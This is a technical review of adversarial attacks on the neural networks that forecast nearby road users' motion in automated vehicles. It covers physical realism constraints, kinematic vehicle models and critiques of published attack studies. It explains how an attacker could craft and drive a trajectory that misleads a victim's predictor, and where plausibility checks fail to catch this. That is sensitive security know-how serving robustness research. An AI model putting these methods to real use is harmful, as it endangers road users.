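# Physical Realism Constraints in Adversarial Attacks on Trajectory Prediction

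## What an attack on trajectory prediction changes, and what limits it

Trajectory prediction is the part of an automated vehicle's software that forecasts where nearby cars, cyclists and pedestrians will be over the next few seconds. It runs after the perception system has tracked those road users. The planner then uses the forecasts to choose the vehicle's own path, for example by braking when a neighbouring car is forecast to cut in.

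Most modern trajectory predictors are deep neural networks, and as with image classifiers, a small, carefully chosen change to the input can make the output badly wrong. The input is a record of past motion, so the changes available to an attacker are harder to define than for an image, because a car's mass, tyres and steering limit how far it can move or turn in a tenth of a second. Physical realism constraints limit the altered motion to what a real vehicle or person could produce and what would still pass for ordinary traffic. Without them, an attack can cause metres of forecast error using a motion that nobody could perform.

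### What a trajectory predictor computes

A predictor's input is the *history*, a short list of positions at a fixed time step Δt, usually with the histories of nearby road users. Some also take headings, speeds or a map. The output is a list of forecast positions at the same time step, which researchers compare with the *future*, the positions that actually followed.

Sampling rates vary fivefold across common set-ups, and this matters more for physical realism than almost any other detail of the set-up. On nuScenes, a public dataset of urban driving, the standard set-up samples positions at 2 Hz and uses 4 past steps (about two seconds) to predict 12 future steps (six seconds). *On Adversarial Robustness of Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2022) uses both nuScenes and the highway recordings of NGSIM, the latter at 5 Hz with 15 past steps and 25 future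 steps. It also attacks, in a simulator, the predictor in Baidu's driving software Apollo 6.0, which takes two seconds of history at 10 Hz. According to the paper, predictors usually take two to three seconds of history at 2 to 10 Hz.

Two error measures dominate. For a forecast ŷ(t) and a true future y(t) over T steps,

$$\mathrm{ADE}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert \hat y(t)-y(t)\rVert ,\qquad \mathrm{FDE}=\lVert \hat y(T)-y(T)\rVert .$$

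The average displacement error (ADE) is the mean distance between the predicted and actual positions, and the final displacement error (FDE) is that distance at the last time step.

Neither number is easy to compare between studies. Many predictors return several possible futures, and studies score these differently. Zhang and colleagues scored only the most probable forecast, while *Realistic Adversarial Attacks for Robustness Evaluation of Trajectory Prediction Models* (Schumann, Hagenus and colleagues, 2025) averaged over 100 sampled forecasts. The forecast horizon and driving scenario matter even more. Trajectron++, a 2020 predictor that appears in most of this literature, has an unattacked ADE of 0.115 m in the study by Schumann and colleagues, which forecasts 1.2 seconds of left turns. In *AdvDO* (Cao, Xiao and colleagues, 2022), the same predictor with a map has an unattacked ADE of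 1.88 m on six-second forecasts of varied city traffic.

A large average displacement error (ADE) also does not necessarily lead to a collision or other danger. Zhang and colleagues used an average deviation of half a lane width, about 1.85 m, as the threshold at which a planner would probably react differently. Cao and colleagues went further and ran planners on the corrupted forecasts to see what happened.

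### The attack as an optimisation problem

Write X for the history of one vehicle, δ for the perturbation (the change the attacker makes to it), P for the predictor and E for an error measure such as ADE. The attacker wants

$$\max_{\delta\in C}\; E\big(P(X+\delta),\,Y\big),$$

where Y is the true future and C is the set of perturbations that the rules of the attack allow. Other goals fit the same form with a different E. An attacker may push the forecast sideways to suggest a lane change, or pull it towards the victim's own path so that the planner foresees a collision.

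The standard way to search for δ is projected gradient descent, which needs white-box access, meaning access to the model's internals. It repeats two moves. The first computes how the error would respond to a tiny shift of each entry of δ, and takes a step of size α in the direction that raises the error:

$$\hat\delta^{\,m-1}=\delta^{\,m-1}+\alpha\,\nabla_{\delta}E .$$

That step may leave the allowed set, so the second move replaces the result with the closest allowed perturbation:

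$$\delta^{\,m}=\arg\min_{v\in C}\lVert v-\hat\delta^{\,m-1}\rVert .$$

If C only requires that no point move more than a metre, projection simply returns any point outside its one-metre circle to the circle's edge. Limits on speed or acceleration tie neighbouring points together, so the closest allowed perturbation has no such simple formula. Published attacks differ largely in what they do instead. They typically run for thirty to a hundred rounds. The search can stall before it finds the most damaging perturbation, so the error it reaches is a lower bound on the worst case within C.

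Black-box attackers, who have only the model's outputs, can test many candidate perturbations and keep improving the best ones. They may also be able to compute δ on a substitute model, since *Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction* (2026) describes such attacks as remarkably transferable between models trained on similar data. The study still used Trajectron++, alongside a newer predictor called ADAPT, and found very little earlier research on countering these attacks.

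The meaning of the result depends on C. For an image, C is usually a cap on how much each pixel may change, and any combination of small pixel changes is a possible image file. *DTP-Attack* (2026) contrasts this with trajectory data, which must satisfy physical constraints and stay coherent in time. The attack searches C for inputs that maximise error, so if C contains histories no car could produce, the search may well return one.

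A vehicle's software makes a new forecast at every time step, using a history that has moved forward by one position. A single-frame attack corrupts one of these forecasts, while a multi-frame attack must corrupt several in a row with one continuous trajectory. If each history contains six positions, consecutive histories share five of them, so the attacker cannot tune each forecast separately. Six consecutive forecasts depend on 11 positions in total, whereas six independent attacks could alter 36.

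### Driving the history or writing it

How strict C should be depends on how the altered history reaches the predictor. In the *attacker-driven vehicle* threat model, the attacker produces the history by driving a car near the victim. Zhang and colleagues, who say they were the first to attack trajectory prediction under real-world constraints, describe the procedure. The attacker picks a period just ahead, forecasts how the surrounding traffic will move during it, computes the adversarial trajectory, and drives exactly along it, possibly using software to control the car. The victim's sensors work as designed throughout. In their example, a car going straight appears to be starting a lane change, and the victim brakes on a highway to let it in.

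Cao and colleagues used the same threat model but assumed the attacker also knows the predictor's parameters and the past and future paths of everyone in the scene. They justified this with Kerckhoffs's principle, the rule in cryptography that a system should stay secure even when the enemy knows how it works. The assumption is reasonable for motivating defences, but it overstates what an attacker in traffic would know. It also leaves open whether anyone could drive such a trajectory accurately enough.

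An attacker could instead write false positions into the predictor's input. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks on robots and vehicles, similarly distinguishes digital attacks on cameras, which change pixel values, from physical attacks, which change things in the world such as road signs. One digital attack it lists intercepts the camera's data before the operating system processes it. An attacker who intercepted the data one stage later, between the tracker and the predictor, could change a car's recorded past positions arbitrarily.

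An attacker who feeds false data to the predictor is not limited by what a vehicle can physically do. Physical plausibility matters only if the software checks for it and rejects implausible input, and then the check sets the limit. The attacker could even supply a different version of the recorded past for each forecast, whereas a driver cannot change where the car has already been. The two attacks also have to be scored differently. False data do not move the real car, so the forecast can still be compared with the car's recorded future. If an attacker drives the perturbed trajectory instead, that comparison is no longer valid, because the recorded future follows from the original trajectory, which the car did not drive.

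A defender worried about intruders in the vehicle's network should therefore want results under loose physical limits. But most papers justify their attacks by supposing that the attacker drives another vehicle, and that attacker cannot produce a trajectory history that is impossible to drive.

### Three demands behind the word "realistic"

Researchers describe their attacks as realistic, natural or feasible, and use these words to mean up to three things: the vehicle can execute the motion, the manoeuvre stays the same, and nobody notices the attack. Their requirements only partly overlap. Zhang and colleagues wanted trajectories that obey physical rules and represent normal rather than reckless driving, while Cao and colleagues wanted trajectories that are dynamically feasible and close to the original path.

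A trajectory is *dynamically feasible* if it stays within the acceleration, braking and steering limits of the vehicle that has to follow it. A sports car and a loaded truck have different limits, but for a given vehicle and road surface, feasibility can be determined numerically.

The altered history should keep the original manoeuvre so that the forecast error reflects the predictor's mistakes. If the altered history shows a car starting to change lanes, a forecast of a lane change is correct, but scoring it against the original straight path counts it as an error. Cao and colleagues gave this reason for staying close to the original. The usual tool is a *deviation bound*, the largest distance any point may move, which is based on lane geometry. Zhang and colleagues set it at 1 m because a 1.7 m wide car in the middle of a 3.7 m lane has 1 m to spare on each side. Schumann and colleagues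 assumed a 3.5 m lane and set it at 0.9 m.

Whether an attack is noticed depends on the observer. A human driver in the next lane judges by eye whether a car is moving oddly, while software can calculate and check the car's acceleration from its positions. Schumann and colleagues point out that simple filters on acceleration and steering would catch the undrivable trajectories that many attacks produce.

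A trajectory can meet one of the three demands and fail another. A car can make an emergency stop on an empty road, but anyone behind will notice it. A slow drift across the lane marking is drivable and unremarkable, but it changes the manoeuvre. No car can follow a zigzag of ten centimetres between successive points at 10 Hz, even though the zigzag stays within the lane and would hardly show on a map.

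### Acceleration and curvature in the kinematic bicycle model

To decide whether a list of positions is drivable, researchers need a model that links positions to what a driver controls. The common choice is the kinematic bicycle model, which merges the two front wheels into one and the two rear wheels into one. In the form Schumann and colleagues use, the controls at each step are the acceleration a and the curvature κ, the inverse of the turning radius. Over one time step the speed v changes by the acceleration times Δt, and the heading θ turns by the distance covered times the curvature:

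$$v_{t+1}-v_t=\Delta t\,a_t,\qquad \theta_{t+1}-\theta_t=\Delta t\,v_t\,\kappa_t.$$

The car then moves at its new speed in its new direction, which gives the next position p = (x, y):

$$p_{t+1}=p_t+\Delta t\,v_{t+1}\,\big(\cos\theta_{t+1},\ \sin\theta_{t+1}\big).$$

Cao and colleagues put the old speed and heading into the position update, a difference that vanishes as Δt shrinks. The model also runs backwards. Successive positions give speeds and headings, and these give the controls:

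$$a_t=\frac{v_{t+1}-v_t}{\Delta t},\qquad \kappa_t=\frac{\theta_{t+1}-\theta_t}{v_t\,\Delta t}.$$

An attacker can move the recorded points directly, which is a *position-space attack*, or change the car's acceleration a and curvature κ, which is a *control-space attack*. In a control-space attack, a motion model computes the points from a and κ, so the car cannot jump sideways.

A car's steering geometry limits how tightly its path can curve. For a car with 2.7 m between its axles, its centre of gravity halfway between them and its front wheels turned by 30 degrees, the steering equations in *Guaranteeing Consistency in a Motion Planning and Control Architecture* (Polack, Altché and colleagues, 2018) give a curvature of about 0.21 per metre, or a turning radius just under five metres. Schumann and colleagues cap curvature at 0.2 per metre.

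The curvature cap of 0.2 m⁻¹ is realistic only at low speeds, because a faster car runs out of grip long before it reaches its steering limit. Cornering at speed v and curvature κ requires a sideways acceleration of v²κ, and friction can supply at most μg, where μ is the friction coefficient between tyre and road and g is gravitational acceleration. *Speed trajectory planning at signalized intersections using sequential convex optimization* (2017) states the same limit as a top speed of v = √(Rgμ) for a turn of radius R. With μ = 1 and a radius of 5 m, which corresponds to the cap, the top speed is 7 m/s, or 25 km/h. At 15 m/s, a curvature of 0.2 m⁻¹ would require a sideways acceleration of 45 m/s², and friction limits the car to a curvature of about 0.04 m⁻¹.

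The kinematic model ignores slipping and skidding. Polack and colleagues compared it with a much more detailed vehicle simulation on constant curves and concluded that it holds only while sideways acceleration stays below 0.5μg, or 4.9 m/s² on a dry road. Braking and cornering also draw on the same grip, so an attack that caps acceleration and curvature separately can still combine them in a way that exceeds what the tyres can deliver, especially in fast turns.

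### Why a distance limit does not make motion drivable

The deviation bound keeps the vehicle in its lane, but it does not limit how abruptly the shift can change from one point to the next. More abrupt changes require more acceleration.

Suppose a car moves at constant velocity and the attacker displaces a single recorded point by a distance d. The acceleration computed at that point comes from three successive positions,

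$$a_t=\frac{p_{t+1}-2p_t+p_{t-1}}{\Delta t^{2}},$$

and the displaced position enters with a factor of two. The acceleration there changes by 2d/Δt². The time step enters squared, so the same shift is 25 times more violent at 10 Hz than at 2 Hz.

| Shift of one point | 2 Hz (Δt = 0.5 s) | 5 Hz (Δt = 0.2 s) | 10 Hz (Δt = 0.1 s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 m | 0.4 m/s² | 2.5 m/s² | 10 m/s² |
| 0.2 m | 1.6 m/s² | 10 m/s² | 40 m/s² |
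| 1 m | 8 m/s² | 50 m/s² | 200 m/s² |

*Can Physics Teaching be improved by Explanation of Tricks with a Motorcycle?* (2010) gives a friction coefficient of 1 for good commercial tyres on a dry, clean track, which limits acceleration and braking to g, about 9.8 m/s². *Autonomous Emergency Braking With Driver-In-The-Loop* (2024) gives 10.8 m/s² for using the full friction of a dry road. Ordinary vehicles reach somewhat less. *Longitudinal Control of Vehicles in Traffic Microsimulation* (2020) lists peak decelerations for ten models, from a Honda Civic to a single-unit truck, that work out to 7.5 to 8.5 m/s².

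Shifting a single point by 0.2 m in a trajectory sampled at 2 Hz requires only gentle braking, about a fifth of what an ordinary car can do. At 10 Hz, the same shift requires 40 m/s², roughly four times the grip of good tyres on a dry road. If acceleration is limited to 8 m/s², a single point can move by 1 m at 2 Hz and by 4 cm at 10 Hz.

Sideways shifts can also exceed the steering limit. If a car travels at 5 m/s and one point is moved 0.2 m to the left, the resulting curvature depends on the sampling rate. At 2 Hz, the points are 2.5 m apart and the curvature is 0.06 per metre, an easy turn. At 10 Hz, the points are 0.5 m apart, the heading changes by 44 degrees in one step, and the curvature is 1.4 per metre, seven times the limit.

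Schumann and colleagues measured the effect on 10 Hz recordings of left turns from a driving simulator. When they attacked positions directly, with a 0.9 m bound, the points moved by 0.195 m on average. Following the resulting histories would require an average acceleration of 53 m/s², compared with 0.5 m/s² in the original recordings, and turning radii of about five centimetres.

Large shifts are still possible. A car that starts level with its original path can be a metre to the side of it two seconds later with about 1 m/s² of sideways acceleration, half the time in each direction. A zigzag between one metre left and one metre right from one sample to the next at 10 Hz satisfies the same one-metre bound but needs 400 m/s². *SA-Attack* (2024) limits each shift to 1 m, warns that the resulting reference trajectory may not be feasible, and then simulates a vehicle following it to obtain one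 that is. Certified defences can use similarly loose bounds. In *TrajRS*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) compute a robust radius for pedestrian predictors, which is the size of perturbation up to which their guarantee holds. Such a guarantee has to cover histories too erratic for any pedestrian to walk as well as those somebody could, so it may be stricter than an attacker on foot would require.

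In an unaltered recording sampled at 10 Hz, a tracking error of five centimetres in one point looks like an acceleration of 10 m/s², so even a calm driver's unfiltered trajectory can fail a physical check. For this reason, Schumann and colleagues smoothed their recordings before using them. A detector that rejects every history whose acceleration exceeds the tyre limit would need similar smoothing to avoid rejecting ordinary traffic.

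A low sampling rate mostly weakens the check on whether an attack is drivable, without making the attack itself more drivable. The acceleration computed from three positions is a weighted average of the true acceleration over two time steps, so the true peak is at least that high and may be much higher. Suppose a car accelerates at 8 m/s² for a quarter of a second, then brakes equally hard for a quarter of a second. If its position is sampled at 2 Hz, just before and just after this maneuver, the computed accelerations are only 2 m/s². The standard nuScenes history of four points yields just two acceleration values. Cao and colleagues considered such sparse data one of the main obstacles to judging realism, and reconstructed a denser trajectory between the recorded points before estimating acceleration or curvature.

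## Limits taken from driving data: the 2022 attack of Zhang and colleagues

Zhang and colleagues took their limits from recorded traffic rather than vehicle specifications. They reasoned that an altered history will look like normal driving if its speed, acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) stay within the dataset's usual range. A separate deviation bound keeps the car in its lane. Cao and colleagues later objected to limits chosen this way, and they were partly right.

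### The one-metre deviation bound

The 1 m bound is the space on each side of a 1.7 m wide car centred in a 3.7 m lane. A car that already drives 0.4 m left of centre has only 0.6 m on that side, so a 1 m shift to the left would put it over the line. The bound also applies to shifts along the lane, where lane width is no basis for choosing a limit. At 2 Hz, moving one point 1 m back and the next 1 m forward adds 4 m/s (14 km/h) to the car's apparent speed between them. Zhang and colleagues treated the bound as adjustable, with smaller values giving stealthier attacks, and they also report results for 0.2 m.

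Cao and colleagues also allow a deviation of 1 m, which they describe as half a lane width. Half of a 3.7 m lane is 1.85 m, whereas 1 m is the space between the car and the edge of the lane.

### Three standard deviations from the mean

For the statistical bounds, Zhang and colleagues went through every trajectory in each test dataset. They calculated the mean μ and standard deviation σ of five quantities: speed, acceleration along and across the direction of travel, and the jerk in each of those directions. A perturbed trajectory had to keep all five within μ ± 3σ. The authors also checked by hand that the resulting limits were physically reasonable. In their supplement, Zhang and colleagues list the upper limits:

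| Dataset | Speed (m/s) | Longitudinal acceleration (m/s²) | Lateral acceleration (m/s²) | Longitudinal jerk (m/s³) | Lateral jerk (m/s³) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apolloscape (city, 2 Hz) | 21.078 | 9.914 | 1.912 | 16.836 | 3.154 |
| NGSIM (highway, 5 Hz) | 20.830 | 1.455 | 0.620 | 1.955 | 0.925 |
| nuScenes (city, 2 Hz) | 17.198 | 2.550 | 0.936 | 3.914 | 1.070 |

These limits restrict jagged perturbations far more than the one-metre bound does. For a car moving at constant speed on a straight road, shifting one recorded point by a distance d along the lane changes the computed acceleration by up to 2d/Δt². It changes the jerk, which is calculated from four successive points using simple differences, by up to 3d/Δt³. The jerk limit is the tighter one in all three datasets, and it caps the shift at 70 cm for Apolloscape, 16 cm for nuScenes and 5 mm for NGSIM. The caps for a sideways shift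 are 13 cm, 4 cm and 2 mm, respectively. An attacker can still move points further by spreading the change smoothly over several of them.

The check also includes three unaltered points on each side of the perturbed stretch. The three after it belong to the recorded future, so a car that follows the altered history must be able to rejoin its recorded path within the same limits. Scoring the forecast against the recorded future is therefore fairer than it would be if the altered history could end anywhere, at any speed.

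However, each limit applies to only one step at a time. The altered history of a car driving at steady speed can pass even if its jerk comes close to the limit at many steps in a row, alternating between forwards and backwards. If the data followed a normal distribution, a single value that extreme would be rare, and a long run of them would be even rarer.

### How one bad step weakens the whole attack

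Gradient steps regularly produce perturbations that break a limit. Zhang and colleagues then multiply the entire perturbation δ by one factor θ, choosing the largest that satisfies every limit:

$$\max\ \theta\quad\text{subject to}\quad \theta\,\delta\in C,\qquad 0\le\theta\le 1.$$

Suppose a nuScenes car drives straight at constant speed, and δ moves the four points of its history 15 cm forward, 20 cm forward, 20 cm back and 15 cm back. Only the step between the second and third points breaks a limit. Its jerk is 7.2 m/s³ and the limit is 3.914 m/s³, so θ is 0.54. Multiplying δ by θ brings that jerk down to the limit. It also reduces the jerk at the other steps from at most 2.8 m/s³ to at most 1.5 m/s³, about two fifths of the limit, and the shift of the two outer points from 15 cm to 8 cm.

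Projection onto the closest allowed perturbation would mainly change the points around the step that breaks a limit. Rescaling is simpler because it searches over a single number, but it weakens the attack more than the limits require. This weakening is likely to be greater for longer histories, because any step can break any of the limits and the worst violation sets θ for all steps. The errors that Zhang and colleagues report may therefore be well below the worst case that their limits allow.

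The equation also has no solution for some recordings. If a driver braked harder than the limit in the original recording, the trajectory violates the limit even at θ = 0. With a three-sigma rule, a few drivers normally exceed the limit in this way.

The white-box search is projected gradient descent with this rescaling in place of the projection. It starts from a random perturbation and runs for at most 100 rounds. The black-box version uses particle swarm optimisation, in which ten candidate perturbations move towards the best results found so far. On Apolloscape the two versions did about equally well, though the black-box perturbations were larger. Zhang and colleagues attribute the similar results to the small search space. An Apolloscape history has six points, so the attacker has only twelve numbers to choose.

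### Single-frame results

Zhang and colleagues tested three predictors, all from 2019 or 2020, on 100 randomly chosen scenarios from each of three datasets. FQA forecasts from positions alone. GRIP++ adds headings, and Trajectron++ adds speeds, accelerations and, on nuScenes, a map. Counting Trajectron++ with and without the map separately gives ten combinations of predictor and dataset. The researchers attacked every scenario six times per combination, once for ADE, once for FDE, and once for each direction in which they tried to push the forecast: left, right, ahead and behind.

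Zhang and colleagues report that the white-box attack on a single forecast raised ADE by 167% and FDE by 150% on average. The forecasts moved by an average of 2.03 m sideways and 3.84 m along the road in the attacks aimed at those directions, and 62.2% of attacks exceeded the half-lane threshold of 1.85 m. The ADE values for the ten combinations, in metres before and after the attack, vary widely:

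| Predictor | Apolloscape | NGSIM | nuScenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRIP++ | 1.97 → 7.14 | 7.29 → 9.24 | 5.46 → 8.32 |
| FQA | 2.37 → 5.64 | 5.44 → 7.05 | 5.28 → 7.83 |
| Trajectron++ without map | 1.31 → 7.11 | 2.31 → 9.64 | 5.31 → 8.73 |
| Trajectron++ with map | – | – | 2.69 → 6.81 |

The increases in prediction error range from 27% for GRIP++ on NGSIM to 443% for Trajectron++ on Apolloscape. Their average is 154%, closer to the "around 150%" in the paper's introduction than to the 167% elsewhere in its text. The total error in metres rises by only 97%, because the largest percentage increases come from predictors that were very accurate before the attack.

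Apolloscape has by far the loosest limits, and every predictor's error increases greatly on it, even though its forecasts cover only three seconds, compared with five for NGSIM and six for nuScenes. The limits don't fully explain the errors, since Trajectron++ did worst of all on NGSIM, where they are tightest. This is probably because Trajectron++ also uses speeds and accelerations calculated from the positions, and at 5 Hz a shift of a few centimetres changes those noticeably. Zhang and colleagues argue that such features generally give an attacker more ways to influence a forecast, because a change to any position affects them. FQA relies mostly on the last two positions and had the lowest error under attack on Apolloscape and NGSIM, although it was less accurate than Trajectron++ on unaltered data.

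On nuScenes, using the map cut the error under attack from 8.73 m to 6.81 m. When Zhang and colleagues removed half or all of the other road users from the Apolloscape scenes, the error under attack stayed about the same, so the attacked car's own history accounts for most of the increase in error.

The result with the smallest shifts is the easiest to defend as physically realistic. At 2 Hz, shifts of up to 0.2 m can change a computed acceleration by at most 3.2 m/s², well within a car's braking ability. On Apolloscape, the attack still raised ADE by 86% and FDE by 80% with this bound, compared with 239% and 206% with the one-metre bound. The 0.2 m attack moved the forecasts by an average of 1.31 m sideways and 1.40 m along the road, and pushed 27% of them past the half-lane threshold.

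Even so, a car might not be able to follow every such history. Suppose the shifts alternate between 0.2 m ahead and 0.2 m behind. The acceleration computed from the sampled points is 3.2 m/s² and the jerk is 12.8 m/s³, so this passes all the Apolloscape limits. To hit those points while moving continuously, the car would have to switch between accelerating and braking at about 6.4 m/s². A car that takes eight seconds to reach 100 km/h from a standstill, an average of 3.5 m/s², could brake that hard but not accelerate that hard. A smoother perturbation would require less acceleration and braking, but Zhang and colleagues observed that their adversarial trajectories change acceleration frequently, a pattern they also used to build a detector.

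Part of the error at this bound also does not require a weakness specific to neural networks. If a forecaster simply extends the last measured velocity, moving the final point 0.2 m forward and the one before it 0.2 m back raises the apparent speed by 0.8 m/s and puts the three-second forecast 1.6 m too far ahead on average. Those shifts satisfy the Apolloscape limits, and the error is slightly larger than the 1.40 m that the attack achieved against the three learned predictors. An attacker who can change the measured speed just before the forecast will mislead almost any method that relies on recent speed.

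All these figures are for attacks on one forecast at a time. The effect is weaker when one trajectory has to cause errors in several consecutive forecasts.

### What the spread of limits says about the data

Apolloscape and nuScenes both record city traffic at 2 Hz, yet the limit on longitudinal acceleration is 9.9 m/s² for Apolloscape and 2.55 m/s² for nuScenes. Differences in how the datasets were recorded, labelled and filtered are a more plausible cause than drivers in one set of cities braking and accelerating about four times as hard as those in the other.

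If the mean acceleration is close to zero, the Apolloscape limit implies a standard deviation of about 3.3 m/s². If the values are also normally distributed, 24% of measurements would exceed 0.4g (3.9 m/s²), a common threshold for harsh driving. In *trajdata*, Ivanovic, Song and colleagues (2023) compared eight public datasets, including nuScenes but not Apolloscape, and found such harsh driving in fewer than 1% of vehicles. Apolloscape therefore probably has either very noisy positions or a few very large errors.

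A few tracking errors would be enough to produce such a high limit, because the standard deviation squares each value's distance from the mean. If 999 of a thousand acceleration values are zero and one is 100 m/s², the standard deviation is 3.2 m/s², and three times that is 9.5 m/s², almost the Apolloscape limit. At 2 Hz, a tracker produces a value of 100 m/s² if it misplaces a single point by 12.5 m, for instance by briefly confusing two cars.

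Ordinary measurement noise works differently, by affecting every point a little. If each position carries an independent error with standard deviation s, the acceleration computed from three points has an error of

$$\sigma_a=\frac{\sqrt{6}\,s}{\Delta t^{2}}.$$

Position errors of 34 cm would be enough to produce the whole Apolloscape limit even if every car had driven at constant speed. The corresponding errors are 9 cm for nuScenes and 8 mm for NGSIM.

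Eight millimetres is suspiciously good for NGSIM, which has a reputation for noise. *Estimating Acceleration and Lane-Changing Dynamics Based on NGSIM Trajectory Data* (2008) describes raw recordings in which a driver appears to switch between hard acceleration and hard braking several times a second. *X-TRACK* (2025), a paper on physics-aware trajectory prediction, also cites evidence of unrealistically large accelerations in the dataset. A limit of 1.455 m/s² is hard to reconcile with such raw data. Somebody had probably smoothed the recordings before Zhang and colleagues computed their statistics. If so, the limit depends on the smoothing filter as well as on the drivers.

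The recording method can matter just as much. Ivanovic and colleagues found that a dataset filmed from drones had rates of harsh acceleration several orders of magnitude below those of the other datasets they compared, which they attribute to the view from above. They also warn that accelerations computed from differences between positions overstate the true spread. Parked cars, which are among the 17.5% of road users in nuScenes that never move, instead lower the standard deviation because their accelerations are zero. An attacker's permitted acceleration would therefore depend partly on how many parked cars the recording vehicle drove past.

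Zhang and colleagues justify the factor of three by saying that it covers 99.9% of a normal distribution. The correct figure is 99.7%, but the larger problem is that driving data are not normally distributed. They have a sharp peak near zero and a few very large values. Without assuming a particular distribution, one can guarantee only that at least 89% of the values lie within three standard deviations of the mean.

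*Massive Trajectory Matching and Construction from Aerial Videos* (2022), which reconstructs traffic from overhead footage, takes ±9 m/s² as the physical limit for vehicle acceleration and ±3 m/s² as the comfortable range. Measured against these independent values, the three-sigma rule permits accelerations beyond the physical limit on Apolloscape and excludes the upper end of the comfortable range on nuScenes. Differences in attack results between the two datasets therefore partly reflect how much acceleration the rule allows on each.

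### Slow cars and impossible turns

None of the five statistical bounds limits curvature directly. Only the limit on lateral acceleration restricts turning, and its effect depends on what the term means. Zhang and colleagues name the quantity without giving a formula. For their error measures, they define the longitudinal direction as the line from one position to the next. If the same convention applies to the limits, lateral acceleration is the part of the acceleration at right angles to the motion. *Temporally-Continuous Probabilistic Prediction using Polynomial Trajectory Parameterization* (2020) writes this out for a velocity v and an acceleration a:

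$$a_{\text{lat}}=\frac{\mathbf a\times\mathbf v}{\lVert\mathbf v\rVert}.$$

On a curved path its magnitude is v²κ. The nuScenes limit then becomes

$$\kappa\le\frac{0.936\ \text{m/s}^2}{v^{2}}.$$

At 1 m/s, a slow walking pace, this allows a curvature of 0.94 per metre, or a turning radius of about 1.1 m, while an ordinary car needs about 5 m. The allowed curvature drops to the steering limit of 0.2 per metre at 2.2 m/s (8 km/h), so below that speed the rule allows turns that no ordinary car can make. This threshold is 3.1 m/s for Apolloscape and 1.8 m/s for NGSIM.

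The nuScenes rule would still accept impossible turns at low speeds if the steering limit were somewhat different. *Physically Feasible Vehicle Trajectory Prediction* (Girase, Hoang and colleagues, 2021) bases its limits on a standard mid-size SUV and allows a curvature of up to 0.3 per metre. With that value, the nuScenes rule accepts impossible turns below 1.8 m/s.

The gap matters in city traffic, where cars creep towards stop lines and through junctions. In the extreme case, an attacker could alter the history of a stationary car so that it appears to slide sideways by a metre over several seconds. The speed, acceleration and jerk all stay small, and the path is straight, so its curvature is zero. The positions alone do not show which way the car is facing, so detecting the sideways motion requires the car's measured heading, or a vehicle model that starts from that heading.

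At higher speeds, the same rule forbids turns that any car can make. On a curve with a 10 m radius, typical of a tight turn at a junction, the nuScenes limit caps the car's speed at 3.1 m/s (11 km/h). Taking the curve at 18 km/h produces a lateral acceleration of 2.5 m/s², which is ordinary for a driver but more than twice what the rule allows. A recording of such a turn may therefore break the limit before the attacker changes anything.

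"Lateral acceleration" can be read in other ways. Cao and colleagues describe the original attack as limiting "heading derivatives", meaning how fast the car's direction changes. That rate is vκ, so a fixed cap on it would permit a curvature proportional to 1/v instead of 1/v². Under both readings, the permitted curvature grows without limit as the car slows down, so the gap at low speed remains, but the speed at which it begins depends on the reading.

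### The objection that nuScenes contains accelerations above 20 m/s²

Cao and colleagues argued that dataset statistics are too coarse to keep an attack realistic. In their example, the maximum acceleration in nuScenes exceeds 20 m/s², while a top sports car reaches only about 10 m/s². They concluded that Zhang and colleagues had used incorrect limits.

The example shows that some accelerations derived from nuScenes are errors and that the dataset's maximum is unsuitable as a limit. Zhang and colleagues did not use the maximum. They list a limit of 2.55 m/s² for nuScenes, about an eighth of the figure in the objection. Both numbers can be correct, because a dataset can contain a few extreme values and still have a small standard deviation.

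Those extreme values also seem to be confined to tracks that many researchers discard. Girase and colleagues checked recorded nuScenes trajectories against limits of 8 m/s² for speeding up, 12 m/s² for braking and 10 m/s² for cornering. They excluded parked vehicles and any vehicle with less than six seconds of recorded future, and found no violations. Braking and cornering at both limits together would amount to only 15.6 m/s², so an acceleration of 20 m/s² must come from the vehicles they excluded or from a different way of calculating acceleration.

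The objection is more convincing for Apolloscape, where the listed limit matches that of a top sports car, but Cao and colleagues ran their experiments only on nuScenes. Ordinary vehicles can brake at 7.5 to 8.5 m/s², so replacing the nuScenes limit of 2.55 m/s² with a real car's braking limit would give the attacker more freedom. The dataset limit is too strict as a test of what a car can do. It is better suited to Zhang and colleagues' other aim, excluding reckless driving.

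Cao and colleagues' complaint about turning is stronger, because curvature follows directly from the steering angle and neither lateral acceleration nor the rate of heading change can replace it at low speed. They show one adversarial trajectory from the original attack that turns nearly 90 degrees within a short distance. In their nuScenes tests, about one in ten of the attack's trajectories exceeded their curvature limit.

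## Perturbing acceleration and steering instead of positions: AdvDO

Cao and colleagues designed AdvDO (adversarial dynamic optimisation), a control-space attack. It alters the car's acceleration and the curvature of its path, then uses the kinematic bicycle model to compute the resulting positions.

*AdvSim* (Wang, Pun and colleagues, 2021) had already altered the acceleration and curvature of nearby vehicles to make complete self-driving systems fail in simulation. It treated each system as a black box, and its best optimiser tried 75 candidate trajectories per scene. AdvDO instead computes gradients through both the predictor and the bicycle model, so each step of the search follows the direction in which the error rises fastest. This requires white-box access to the predictor.

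### Rebuilding a dense trajectory from four points

AdvDO's first stage fills in the half-second gaps between the four recorded points of a nuScenes history. It begins with straight lines. If each recorded interval is divided into f steps, the j-th point after the recorded position X⁻ᵗ is

$$D^{-tf+j}=\Big(1-\frac{j}{f}\Big)X^{-t}+\frac{j}{f}\,X^{-t+1}.$$

In the diagram of the method, f is 3, so four recorded points become ten dense ones, a sixth of a second apart.

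No car could drive this first version. Suppose the recorded points are 5 m apart and then 4.5 m apart, so the car slowed from about 10 m/s to 9 m/s. Steady braking at 2 m/s² would explain that. Straight-line interpolation keeps the speed constant within each interval and puts the whole drop into a single step of a sixth of a second, which would take 6 m/s². In general, it makes the acceleration f times too large at each recorded point and zero everywhere else. It does the same to the curvature at a bend.

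AdvDO removes these spikes by running the bicycle model backwards to obtain the acceleration and curvature at every step, and then adjusting these controls u to minimise

$$\mathrm{MSE}(D,X)+l_{\text{dyn}}(\theta,v,a,\kappa).$$

The first term is the mean squared distance between the dense trajectory and the recorded points, and the second penalises headings, speeds, accelerations and curvatures outside the vehicle's limits. Because both terms are penalties, the dense trajectory may miss a recorded point slightly, which is useful if the tracker misplaced it. Cao and colleagues run only five steps of this adjustment, which may be too few to smooth a very jagged recording.

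Many different motions pass through the same four points, so the recovered accelerations may not be the ones the driver actually used. They are still sufficient for an attack, which needs only one drivable motion through the points.

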